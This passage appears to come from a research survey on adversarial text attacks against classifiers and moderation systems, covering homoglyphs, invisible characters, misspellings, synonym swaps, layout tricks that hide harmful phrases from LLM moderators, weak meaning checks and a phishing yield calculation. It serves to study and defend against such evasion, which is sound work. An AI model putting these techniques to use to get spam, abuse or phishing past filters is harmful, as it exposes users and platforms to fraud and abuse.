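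### Layout that people notice and classifiers miss

Formatting can also carry a message that is lost in plain text. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, scattered the parts of short harmful phrases through favourable reviews and used layout and emphasis to make them stand out. A person can piece together the phrase from its appearance, but an automated moderation system mostly receives a sequence of words in which praise breaks up the phrase.

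To find legible layouts, the researchers first asked 120 people to compare designs in pairs, which reduced 108 designs to 21. In a second round, 250 people looked at 21 texts each, said whether they saw harmful content, and typed out what they had seen. The researchers checked these answers by hand because some participants who claimed to recognise the whole phrase had found only a word or two, while others who claimed to have seen only part of it typed out all of it. Ten designs reached the required recognition rate of 80%.

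The top-ranked design had a recognition rate of 92%. Ten moderation systems caught between 45% and 100% of the plain phrases, depending on the system and the type of harm, but none caught more than 17% in any category when the phrases used this design. Yang and colleagues conclude that human recognition and detector response are only weakly linked. People easily read many of the texts that the detectors missed, and the designs that detectors caught more often were also easy to read. A moderation score is therefore a poor estimate of what readers will notice. But the second round included only designs that had already done well with readers, which narrowed the range of legibility and makes any link look weaker.

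The participants knew that they were looking for harmful content, and somebody scrolling through reviews without a warning would probably miss more. Guessing explains little of the result, since people who saw only harmless texts under the same warning reported harm in about 3% of cases. The surrounding praise also accounts for much of the evasion. Mixing the phrase into a review without any emphasis already got past Google's Perspective API about 70% of the time, and the best design raised this to 99%. These texts are legible but obtrusive, because they are meant to catch the eye.

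### What cleaning removes

Le and colleagues tested how well three cleaning steps work: removing accents, replacing homoglyphs with ordinary letters, and correcting spelling with a neural network called NeuSpell. They measured attack success rates against RoBERTa, averaged over the three tasks. The version of DeepWordBug they tested used homoglyphs instead of typing errors.

| Attack | No cleaning | Accents removed | Homoglyphs also replaced | Spelling also corrected |
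| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VIPER (accents) | 100% | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| DeepWordBug (homoglyphs) | 44% | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| TextBugger (typing errors) | 79% | 79% | 81% | 64% |
| ANTHRO (real misspellings) | 85% | 85% | 87% | 84% |

Replacing unusual characters by rule nearly stops the attacks that rely on them, but spelling correction barely affects ANTHRO. Spelling correctors are trained on common errors or random letter changes, and many real misspellings fit neither pattern. The attacker also tries many spellings of each word and needs only one that the corrector misses.

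Cleaning probably does some harm to ordinary text, though Le and colleagues give no figures for it. Removing accents turns "résumé" into "resume", and replacing every Cyrillic lookalike would garble a Russian message. Deleting all zero-width characters would damage Persian, which uses one of them in normal spelling. A safer rule is to replace lookalikes only in words that mix alphabets. A program also needs a separate list of confusable characters, which the Unicode Consortium publishes, because standard Unicode normalisation treats the Latin and Cyrillic "a" as different letters.

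Reading the rendered page with optical character recognition (OCR) deals with invisible characters, reordering and masked fonts together, because the program works from the same image a person sees. It leaves ordinary misspellings unchanged, takes more computing time and makes errors of its own. A later section describes tests of OCR on altered scientific papers. For PDFs, a check that takes less computing time is to draw each character of an embedded font once and compare its shape with the character its code stands for. Attackers can also tamper with the OCR software itself. *Invisible Threats* (2023) describes OCR software altered to insert invisible characters whenever an image contains a certain pattern, so the output needs cleaning as well.

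Another option is to change the classifier. Le and colleagues trained a network that takes only the sound codes of words as input, which cut ANTHRO's success rate to between 2% and 15%. But when the attacker could choose between ANTHRO's misspellings and TextBugger's, the attack succeeded against this network 86% of the time on toxic comments and 92% on cyberbullying. The combined attack succeeded less often, 72% and 67% of the time, against a BERT classifier trained on real misspellings from a separate collection.

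Salman and colleagues similarly found that training on altered messages protected their BERT classifier against edits of the same type but much less against homoglyphs. They recommend running several different classifiers and blocking a message if any of them flags it as spam, which increases false alarms. If five classifiers each wrongly flag 1% of ordinary messages, and their errors are independent, together they flag about 4.9%. That rate may be tolerable for advertising but not for bank passcodes, and Salman and colleagues suggest different settings for the two.

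### Current tokenisers and language models

In 2026, a classifier's tokeniser still affects how well it withstands hidden characters. In tests by Salman and colleagues, invisible characters cut a published RoBERTa model's detection rate from 99.7% to 17.6%, but cut that of their own BERT classifier only from 99.0% to 94.9%. This is probably because BERT's standard tokeniser deletes most such characters, whereas RoBERTa's converts every byte of the text into tokens. Neither tokeniser removes homoglyphs, which reduced the BERT classifier's detection rate to 41.3%.

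Most large language models also use byte-based tokenisers, but their training data contains far more irregular text. Yang and colleagues tested DeepWordBug and TextBugger against 13 moderation systems. DeepWordBug evaded GPT-4o in 9.2% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 5.2%, compared with 62.3% for ShieldGemma 2B, a much smaller model. A version of TextFooler with homoglyphs did little better against the two large models, evading GPT-4o in 10.0% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 7.6%.

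Even these rates may overstate the effect of the edits. The larger ShieldGemma 9B missed 25% to 55% of the unaltered phrases, depending on the category, and 38.2% of the phrases that DeepWordBug had altered. If the 38.2% includes phrases that the model would have missed anyway, the misspellings may have had almost no effect.

Some homoglyphs still work against language models. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models recognise many homoglyphs and restore the original character, but most could not identify one lookalike of the digit 7 that people read easily. The models tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which are no longer the newest, and their successors may recognise more homoglyphs.

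### Passing an edit off as a mistake

*Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), on hiding who wrote a text, divides character edits into human-like ones, such as misspellings, and homoglyph substitutions, which people don't make by accident. Le and colleagues put numbers on a similar distinction. They altered offensive words with each attack and looked for the results in real comments:

| Attack | Used by at least 50 people on Reddit | Found in 34 million news comments |
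| --- | --- | --- |
| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% |
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| VIPER | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug (homoglyphs) | 0% | 0.27% |

ANTHRO's lead is partly built in, because it copies its spellings from online comments. The figures also measure only whether people write a word this way, not whether they do so by mistake. "Ign0rant" is common online because people type it on purpose, often to get past a filter. An author who uses it can therefore pass as human but can hardly call it a typo. A doubled letter or a stray space is easier to explain as a mistake.

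Which words are misspelled also matters. Suppose a careful writer misspells one word in a hundred. The chance that they misspell both "free" and "prize" but spell the other three words of the spam message correctly is about 1 in 10,000. A moderator who sees errors only in the words a filter looks for has good reason to suspect intent, even if each error looks innocent.

An attacker can sometimes pass off invisible characters as accidental. Text copied from a web page can include a zero-width character, and a writer who also uses Arabic or Hebrew may leave a direction mark behind. Neither accident explains why the characters appear only in the middle of "free" and "prize". Masked PDF text is the hardest to explain. Faulty fonts do cause programs to extract gibberish from legitimate documents, but they don't replace one meaningful word with another.

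## Keeping the meaning: how it is defined, enforced and measured

A misspelled "prize" still means "prize" to anyone who can read it. A replaced word or a rewritten sentence may mean something else, so the attacker needs a way to check. Papers on these attacks often run three claims together: the text keeps its class label, the sentence means the same, and each new word is a synonym of the old one. Any of the three can hold while another fails:

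| Task | Original | Altered | Same label? | Same meaning? | Synonyms? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sentiment | The acting is superb | The scenery is superb | yes | no | no |
| topic | The shop is never open on Sundays | The shop is always closed on Sundays | yes | yes | no |
| sentiment | I highly recommend it | I highly urge it | probably | no | yes, but in another sense |
| period of English | Why do you weep? | Wherefore do you weep? | no | yes | yes |

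Whether an altered text must keep its meaning or only the label people would give it depends on the attacker's aim. Someone spreading a particular false story needs the sentence to keep its meaning, while someone who wants a classifier to accept a bad review as a good one only needs readers to still see a bad review. In this report, validity concerns only the label. Jin and colleagues claimed that TextFooler preserves meaning and grammar as well as the label.

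### Four conditions

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, sort the requirements on altered text into four kinds. They illustrate each with a version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it:

| Condition | Violation |
| --- | --- |
| meaning | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| grammar | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
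| overlap (few changed characters) | … thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| non-suspicion (no sign of alteration) | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

The last version keeps the meaning, but "gonna" is out of place in Shakespeare. According to Morris and colleagues, attacks that swap, insert or remove words are meant to satisfy all four conditions. Misspelling attacks are not required to meet the grammar condition, and paraphrase attacks are not required to meet the overlap condition.

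### What the automatic checks miss

Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, writes the usual automatic check on meaning as

S(x, x′) ≥ ε,

where S is a similarity score that a second model gives to the original text x and the altered text x′, and ε is a threshold. The attack therefore has to fool one model and satisfy another, and the second can also be wrong.

Some attacks compare individual words by the cosine between their counter-fitted embeddings. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured how well this cosine separates synonyms in the right sense from unsuitable words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.98 against opposites and at least 0.90 against random words, but only 0.63 against synonyms in the wrong sense. Against other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for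 "recommend", it scored 0.43, so raising the threshold tends to discard the real synonym and keep the ungrammatical form.

Passing a part-of-speech check is weak evidence that a replacement preserves meaning. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", though every replacement kept the original word's part of speech.

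Other attacks compare whole texts by the cosine between their encoder vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

In this constructed example, each sentence has three numbers. The first stands for the subject, the second for the wording and the third for the verdict.

| Sentence | Vector | Cosine with the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The soup was good | (3, 3, 1) | 1 |
| The soup was bad | (3, 3, −1) | 17/19 ≈ 0.89 |
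| We enjoyed the broth | (3, 0, 1) | 10/√190 ≈ 0.73 |

With a threshold of 0.85, the reversed verdict passes and the paraphrase fails. The numbers in a real encoder's vectors aren't labelled this way, but real encoders can make the same mistake. Blagec, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain*, compared 11 pairs of sentences that experts had rated as highly similar with 7 pairs in which an antonym reversed the meaning. Sent2vec, one of six encoders tested, gave the similar pairs an average cosine of 0.706 and the contradictory pairs 0.983. All six gave the contradictory pairs the higher average. The samples are tiny and the encoders old, so the study is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is today.

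Chiang and Lee found much the same with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler and many other attacks use. When they replaced up to ten words in news stories, antonyms lowered the cosine similarity about as slowly as synonyms did, and even random common words left it at roughly 0.80 or higher. Attacks often set their similarity threshold around 0.85 or lower.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, point out another loophole in TextFooler's own check: it compared each new version with the previous one instead of the original, so the text could drift. The threshold was a cosine of 0.878, an angle of about 29 degrees. If every swap turned the vector that far in the same direction, the cosine with the original could fall to 0.54 after two swaps and 0.07 after three. When they kept the thresholds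 but always compared with the original, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news stories and from 90.5% to 49.2% on business reviews.

Grammar checkers catch some of the errors that attacks introduce but miss many others. Morris and colleagues ran the open-source program LanguageTool on altered reviews. It found more errors than in the original in 50% of the reviews altered by TextFooler and 32% of those altered by the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. Many were errors that people hardly ever make, such as "want to knew". Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to a wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per text.

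Perplexity, a language model's measure of how unpredictable a text is, averages over all the words:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln p(wᵢ)),

where N is the number of words and p(wᵢ) the probability of each word given the words before it. Because this is an average, length hides damage. Suppose a swap makes one word a thousand times less probable and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. In a text of 10 words, the perplexity doubles. In a text of 200 words, it rises by only 3.5%. A low perplexity also says nothing about whether the meaning has survived, since "the soup was bad" is as ordinary as "the soup was good".

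### When the check makes the mistake

Morris shows how such errors can inflate a success rate. A classifier had to decide whether a second sentence follows from "Two bearded men sit side by side." It correctly labelled "Two men are sitting down" as following. An attack changed this to "Two women are standing down", which the classifier correctly labelled a contradiction. But the sentence encoder gave the two versions a cosine similarity of 0.93. An attack with a similarity threshold below 0.93 would count this as a success, even though the classifier was right and only the encoder's score was wrong.

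To estimate how common this is, Morris attacked the similarity models directly. The program looked for ways to replace at least three words with their opposites while keeping the similarity score above the threshold. It also rejected any word to which GPT-2 assigned a much lower probability than the original, but some opposites still passed. In one film review, "please" became "displease", "love" became "hate" and "young" became "old", and the cosine similarity was 0.92.

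Morris then compared these results with an ordinary synonym attack under the same thresholds. The ordinary attack succeeded more than twice as often, which suggests that most reported successes are classifier errors. The Universal Sentence Encoder also did better than BERTScore in all nine combinations of classifier and dataset, and Morris calls BERTScore nearly ineffectual as a check. However, the comparison assumes that the ordinary attack, which took its synonyms from WordNet, preserves meaning. Chiang and Lee's results, described below, make this doubtful.

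### Setting the threshold from human ratings

Morris and colleagues asked people what threshold an attack should use. They first showed crowd workers original and altered reviews side by side, with the differences highlighted. The workers rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For each combination of attack and dataset, ten workers rated each of 100 texts. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues propose.

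Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two texts "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ, so earlier studies that asked about similarity probably overstated how well the attacks preserved meaning.

They then set the thresholds in two steps:

1. Workers judged pairs of words, and the researchers compared the ratings with the cosines of the word embeddings. They chose a minimum of 0.9. TextFooler had used 0.5.
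2. With that minimum in place, the researchers generated texts at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had workers rate 100 texts for each. At 0.98, the average worker agreed that the meaning had survived.

They also added LanguageTool, and called the stricter version of TextFooler TFAdjusted. These are the results against BERT classifiers:

| Texts | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Success before | Success after |
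| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The word threshold accounted for most of the drop in attack success. Without it, success on the long film reviews went back up to 87.1%, even with the sentence threshold of 0.98 and the grammar checker still in place. A sentence threshold that looks strict can therefore allow almost any change in a long text, because changing one word barely changes the text's vector. Removing only the grammar checker raised success by about one percentage point.

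The ratings behind the thresholds are noisy. On average, only about five of the ten workers chose the same one of the five possible answers. The filters also let through the kind of swap that Chiang and Lee warn about. TFAdjusted reversed the classifier's prediction for "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" by changing "film" to "films". This is a real weakness of the classifier, because the meaning is nearly intact and the error is tiny, but the attack found it by changing a noun's ending rather than using a synonym.

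### How many replacements are synonyms

Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 news stories altered by PWWS, an attack that takes its replacement words from WordNet. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS pools the lists. Of the 26,600 replacements, 20.2% were synonyms for the sense the word had in the story, 75.4% were synonyms for some other sense, and about 3.8% were other forms of the same word.

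Lists based on embeddings or language models contained even fewer WordNet synonyms. Chiang and Lee collected 30 candidates for each word that TextFooler had replaced:

| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, other sense | Other forms of the word | Opposites | Anything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 1.55 | 0 | 27.22 |
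| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 1.19 | 0.09 | 27.99 |

The test is strict. For the sense of "recommend" that fits a film review, WordNet lists only "commend" as a synonym, and "I highly commend it" sounds odd. The software that assigned each word's sense also makes errors. Some words in the last column may be acceptable in context, but Chiang and Lee didn't ask people to judge them.

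Hauser and colleagues asked people about swaps that attacks had actually made. They collected 100 swaps from each of four attacks on BERT and showed each swap highlighted in its surrounding words. Five crowd workers rated each one from 1 to 7 on whether it preserved the meaning, where 5 means "somewhat agree".

| Attack | Average rating | Swaps rated above 5 | Estimated share of successful attacks that preserve meaning |
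| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

BAE, which masks the original word in BERT's input, came last even though it had the strictest sentence-similarity check of the four, requiring a cosine of at least 0.936.

The last column is a calculation. Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every swap in it is acceptable. If a share q of swaps is acceptable and p(i) is the share of attacks with i swaps, then

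P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) · qⁱ.

For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so 24% of texts with one swap keep their meaning, 5.8% with two and 1.4% with three. The widely quoted figure that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning comes from this calculation.

The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent, so it underestimates the share of valid texts if good swaps cluster in certain texts. If 48% of swaps were acceptable in half the texts and none in the other half, the average would still be 24%, but 11.5% of texts with two swaps would be valid instead of 5.8%. Hauser and colleagues expect the formula to overestimate the share, because several acceptable swaps can together produce a sentence that people reject. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the ratings of single swaps don't depend on the formula, and they are low for all four attacks. However, these ratings concern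 meaning, and a negative review may still be plainly negative after a bad swap.

### What strict filters discard

Strict filters also remove good examples. Hauser and colleagues object that the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 reject swaps that their own workers had accepted at lower scores. They tested lower thresholds, always comparing with the original text. TextFooler succeeded on 22.5% of news stories and 42.6% of business reviews with thresholds of 0.7 for words and 0.85 for sentences, and on 7.5% and 11.1% with 0.8 and 0.90. Morris and colleagues measured sentence similarity with a BERT-based encoder and Hauser and colleagues used the Universal Sentence Encoder, so their sentence thresholds aren't directly comparable. The word thresholds are comparable, and lowering them restores much of the attack's success but also lets through some swaps that people would reject.

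A better search can also recover some of the attack success lost to strict filters. Morris and colleagues kept the strict filters but replaced TextFooler's word-by-word search with a genetic search. Success on film-review sentences rose from 10.6% to 12.0%, and the average number of queries rose from 27 to 4,432.

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, found a larger gain on business reviews, with a different set of filters that stayed the same for every search:

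| Search | Success | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| one word at a time, most important first | 33.7% | 189 |
| beam search, keeping eight versions | 42.7% | 5,546 |
| particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 |

Changing which word swaps were allowed made far more difference. With replacements from the HowNet database and no limit on the distance between word embeddings, the least demanding of these three searches succeeded on 91.9% of the same reviews. The remaining check on meaning was BERTScore, which Morris had found to be weak.

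Together these results suggest that careful word swaps can fool a BERT classifier on roughly a tenth to a third of texts, depending on how strictly "careful" is defined. These rates are far below the published ones, but they may be enough for a spammer who can discard the failures. They are less informative about an attacker who needs one particular document to get through.

### Rewrites and language models as graders

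Word-embedding thresholds don't apply to rewritten sentences, and other automatic scores have performed poorly on them. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes an entry to the CheckThat! evaluation of attacks on misinformation classifiers. Human judges found that only 11% of its altered texts had kept their meaning, while BLEURT, an automatic meaning score, gave much more favorable results. BLEURT scored long texts sentence by sentence and averaged the results, so one reversed sentence could have little effect on the total score. About a quarter of the changes were negations. For example, "Grease did not have a soundtrack" became "Grease did include a soundtrack", which turns a false claim into a true one, so a classifier that changes its answer is correct. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), the paper on TREPAT, cites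 the poor match between automatic scores and human judgment as its reason for having two linguists compare the texts.

Since then, researchers have begun to use large language models as judges. *Q-FAKER* (2025) used ChatGPT alongside automatic scores and human raters. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o to assess whether altered texts kept their meaning and were fluent. In one test, two earlier attacks scored 60.6% and 66.1% on meaning, but 28.4% and 34.5% on fluency.

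The best evidence on whether people agree with such graders comes from *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which concerns attacks on chat models. Two people and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged whether 150 altered texts were equivalent to the originals. The model agreed with each person (Cohen's kappa of 0.68 and 0.64) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.63). Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If both judges answer "equivalent" half the time, a kappa of 0.68 means that they agree on 84% of cases. On a different task, grouping answers to questions about images by meaning, *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) found that models gave exactly the same score as a consensus of two experts in 66% of cases, and came within one point in 91%. Neither result covers fluency or comes from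 attacks on classifiers.

Agreement on a random sample is also a poor measure of how reliable a grader is when an attack uses it as a filter. Suppose the grader wrongly accepts 5% of texts whose meaning has changed, and its errors are independent. An attack that tries 100 such texts has a 99.4% chance of having at least one accepted. An attack can also learn to exploit weak checks during training. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) trained a paraphrasing model to fool a classifier of financial statements while meeting automatic conditions. Its success rate rose about eightfold, but in a small human check only 59% of its texts kept their label, compared with all of those from the untrained paraphraser. If the 59% holds for all its successes, training still produced nearly five times as many valid ones.

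A researcher can reduce this problem by evaluating the finished texts with a grader that was not used in the search, and by having people read a sample. Chiang and Lee also recommend testing each check on deliberately damaged sentences before relying on it, as they did with the wrong verb forms.

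## What "unobtrusive" means, and when it is needed

A text can keep its meaning and still look tampered with. Researchers want altered text to be imperceptible, natural, plausible, unsuspicious or unobtrusive, and they often treat these words as interchangeable. They mean different things:

- An edit is imperceptible if people notice no difference even with the original and the altered text side by side.
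- A text is natural if readers take it for something a person wrote.
- A text is plausible if it looks like an ordinary member of its kind, such as an ordinary review or an ordinary invoice.
- A text is unsuspicious if readers don't believe that a machine has altered it.
- A text is unobtrusive if it doesn't draw the attention of a reader who sees only the altered version.

### What people see and what they suspect

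The idea of imperceptibility comes from research on images. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* says that two texts can't be indistinguishable unless they are the same. That is true of the characters in a file, but not of their appearance on a screen, where a Cyrillic "a" looks like a Latin one. Morris distinguishes visual imperceptibility from semantic imperceptibility, which only requires the meaning to stay the same. The term "semantic imperceptibility" is misleading, because anyone who compares the two versions will see which words changed.

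*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) says that adversarial changes must be imperceptible. But the automatic measures it describes as substitutes for human judgment, such as the number of changed words or the change in meaning, don't show whether a reader would notice anything.

Four edits to an invented review, "The staff were friendly and the food was excellent", show how the qualities come apart:

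| Edit | Altered text | Visible beside the original? | Noticed alone? | Suspicious? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| typing error | The staff were freindly and the food was excellent | yes | often | hardly |
| fluent paraphrase | Friendly staff, and we loved the food | yes | no | no |
| lookalike character | the original, with a Cyrillic "e" in "excellent" | no | no | very, once somebody finds it |
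| awkward synonym | The staff were friendly and the nutriment was excellent | yes | yes | yes |

A reader who notices "freindly" will assume it is a typo. Of the four edits, only the lookalike character is imperceptible, but it is also the hardest to explain if a moderator inspects the characters.

Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, compare two attacks on a real film review that begins "graced with the kind of social texture and realism". A misspelling attack changed "graced" to "gaced". TextFooler produced "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike", which they consider much more suspicious. In their survey, however, people found the misspelling attack's reviews slightly more suspicious on average than TextFooler's. The misspelling attack could alter up to half the words in a review, and several typos in one sentence look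 less accidental than one.

A text can also be natural without being plausible, or the reverse. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, define naturalness as the impression that humans produced the text. They assess it by whether readers suspect alteration, can point out the altered words, find grammatical errors and understand the message. Tonni and colleagues leave out attacks that change a text's style, for example from social media to biblical, because a restyled review would look out of place on a review site. A person could have written it, but it isn't an ordinary review. An automated delivery notice is plausible but not natural, since readers expect such notices to be machine-written. Now that many people write ordinary emails with a language model, seeming machine-written is probably a weaker reason to reject a text than it was in 2023.

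An advertisement in capital letters is obtrusive but not suspicious, because it attracts attention without suggesting that a program swapped its words. Conversely, a shopper may read past a slightly stiff word but call the sentence computer-altered when a survey asks about it. Such surveys tell readers to look for alterations, so they may overstate what people notice in ordinary reading.

### Why an attacker would hide the edit

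The argument that attacks must be unobtrusive has three premises:

1. Once the text has passed the classifier, a person reads it.
2. If the text looks altered, that person acts on the suspicion, for example by deleting or reporting it.
3. This reaction defeats the attacker's purpose.

If all three hold, an altered text that looks altered fails even if it fools the classifier. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue similarly that fake news, hate speech, spam and phishing are ultimately aimed at human readers. In one of their examples, an attack changed the names in a fake news story, which then got past a detector. But the altered story mentions a "Donald Hobo", so few readers would believe it.

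The premises fit some attacks much better than others:

| Text | Who reads it | What must survive | What counts as failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| phishing email | the recipient, sometimes a security team | the request, a working link and the apparent sender | the recipient doubts the sender and deletes or reports the email |
| product review | shoppers and the site's staff | the verdict and the impression of a real customer | shoppers ignore the review, or the site removes it |
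| abusive post | the target, other users and moderators | the insult | the target can't understand it, or a moderator removes it |
| paper under review | the assigned reviewers and the organisers | the scientific content and the look of an ordinary paper | a reviewer or organiser discovers the manipulation |

People read all four. The assumption that a person reads the text is wrong only when just a machine reads it, as with keywords that a website hides from visitors to improve its search ranking.

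The recipient's suspicion matters a great deal in phishing. Tonni and colleagues note that cybersecurity courses tell people to look for errors and other signs of poor writing. A typing error that would be harmless in a restaurant review can therefore make a recipient distrust an email that claims to come from a bank. Because recipients are looking for fraud rather than automated word swaps, asking survey participants only whether a computer altered the text would not measure this suspicion.

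Shoppers who find a review suspicious can easily skip to the next one. They are also used to careless writing, so a single typo is unlikely to matter.

The third premise fails for the abusive post. If the author splits a swear word with a space, the person it targets can see that the author did this to get past a filter, and the insult still works. A moderator will remove the post for the insult, whether or not it looks altered.

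The argument for keeping edits unobtrusive is strongest for a submitted paper. It has few reviewers, and they are supposed to read it closely. The organisers also know who submitted it, and the author may lose more than this one submission if the edit is discovered. Even then, the edit doesn't have to be imperceptible, because reviewers normally have no earlier version to compare the paper with.

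### The case against imperceptibility

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that attackers want to get past the detector and convey the malicious meaning. Limits on sentence similarity or perplexity serve neither goal directly, so an attacker has no reason to obey them. Chen and colleagues rank fooling the detector, preserving the malicious meaning and using few queries above making small changes and writing well.

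Chen and colleagues also criticise two common assumptions about what attackers have. Most attacks require the classifier's probabilities, but a real moderation system usually shows only whether a post went through. Many attacks also require a synonym database or a language model, but people who post abuse mostly try simple tricks.

They built an attack called ROCKET to imitate such people. It adds distracting words that are common in harmless texts, then randomly changes the spelling and spacing until the classifier accepts the text. In one example, the altered post splits a swear word with a space and ends with "peace peace peace". The synonym attack PWWS replaced the same swear word with "bally" and "toaster" with "wassailer".

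They tested the attacks on a BERT classifier that returned only its decision. Human annotators also scored how well the altered texts preserved the malicious meaning, up to a maximum of 2:

| Attack | Success, offensive tweets | Queries, offensive tweets | Meaning score, toxic posts | Success, computer-generated reviews | Success, Enron spam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 | 18.2% | 0.1% |
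| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 | 94.6% | 1.4% |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 85.4% | 22 | 1.03 | 68.8% | 0.0% |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 | 97.2% | 6.5% |

DeepWordBug fooled the classifier on more of the tweets than ROCKET did, but its altered posts lost much more of their abuse. These results support Chen and colleagues' view for abusive posts, where it was already most convincing. Their evidence for other texts is weaker. Every attack failed on at least 93% of the spam emails, so the experiment shows little about what works against a spam filter. ROCKET's 97.2% success rate on computer-generated reviews does not show whether shoppers would trust a review with stray characters and a string of unrelated words.

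ROCKET's texts also had better perplexity scores than the other attacks' texts, although they contained more grammatical errors. Chen and colleagues suspect that the language model used to compute the score was trained on plenty of messy text from social media. A good perplexity score is therefore poor evidence that an edit is unobtrusive.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had raised a broader objection four years earlier, mainly about images. They ask what a realistic attacker is free to do, and describe five sets of rules:

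| Rules | What the attacker may submit |
| --- | --- |
| indistinguishable perturbation | a given object, with changes that nobody can detect |
| content-preserving perturbation | a given object, with any changes that keep its content |
| non-suspicious input | anything that looks real to people |
| content-constrained input | anything that carries a certain payload, such as an advertisement |
| unconstrained input | anything at all |

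Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling example. Attackers often benefit from subtlety, because a subtle attack is easier to deny and works for longer. But if a subtle change doesn't work, they can make an obvious one or start from a different object. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over instead of calculating stickers for it.

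Some readers want the attacker to succeed. People who watch a pirated boxing match will put up with a cropped picture if the cropping gets the stream past a copyright filter. Buyers will likewise put up with misspelled names of banned goods in a text listing if they know the seller misspells them on purpose.

An abusive post only has to carry its payload, while a phishing email must also look real, a combination not listed separately among the five sets. A manipulated paper must keep its particular content and look ordinary.

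In the simplest attack they describe, the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered examples and waits for the classifier to make a mistake. If a spam filter misses 1% of spam, 10,000 of a million unaltered spam messages get through. A defence against subtle edits that raises this error rate to 2% doubles the number. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees in part. He argues that whether attackers can find errors easily and exploit them repeatedly matters more for security than how many errors there are.

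### A requirement or a trade-off

Tonni and colleagues respond to Chen and colleagues with the reviews and phishing emails discussed above, where readers' impressions matter. They also replace the requirement that edits be imperceptible with a graded measure of suspicion. This suits text better because anyone who compares the altered text with the original will nearly always see the edit.

Dyrmishi and colleagues go further and claim that invalid or unnatural examples are not relevant threats. One of their examples, hate speech that no longer comes across as hateful, fails because it has lost its meaning. Chen and colleagues also put preserved meaning first, so the disagreement is about text that keeps its meaning but looks altered.

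Dyrmishi and colleagues left character edits out of their survey because people notice them easily and spelling checkers can reverse them. But the targets of abuse can notice a misspelling and still feel insulted, and in tests by Le and colleagues, spelling correction barely affected misspellings copied from real users.

Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news get more of the response the attacker wants if they are fluent. They want to give fluency less weight only when it conflicts with a more important goal. For mass mail, the trade-off can be written as

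responses = emails sent × share that passes the filter × share of recipients who respond.

Suppose a fraudster sends 10,000 phishing emails:

| Version | Passes the filter | Recipients who respond | Responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| unaltered | 5% | 2% | 10 |
| clumsy edits | 60% | 0.5% | 30 |
| careful edits | 30% | 2% | 60 |

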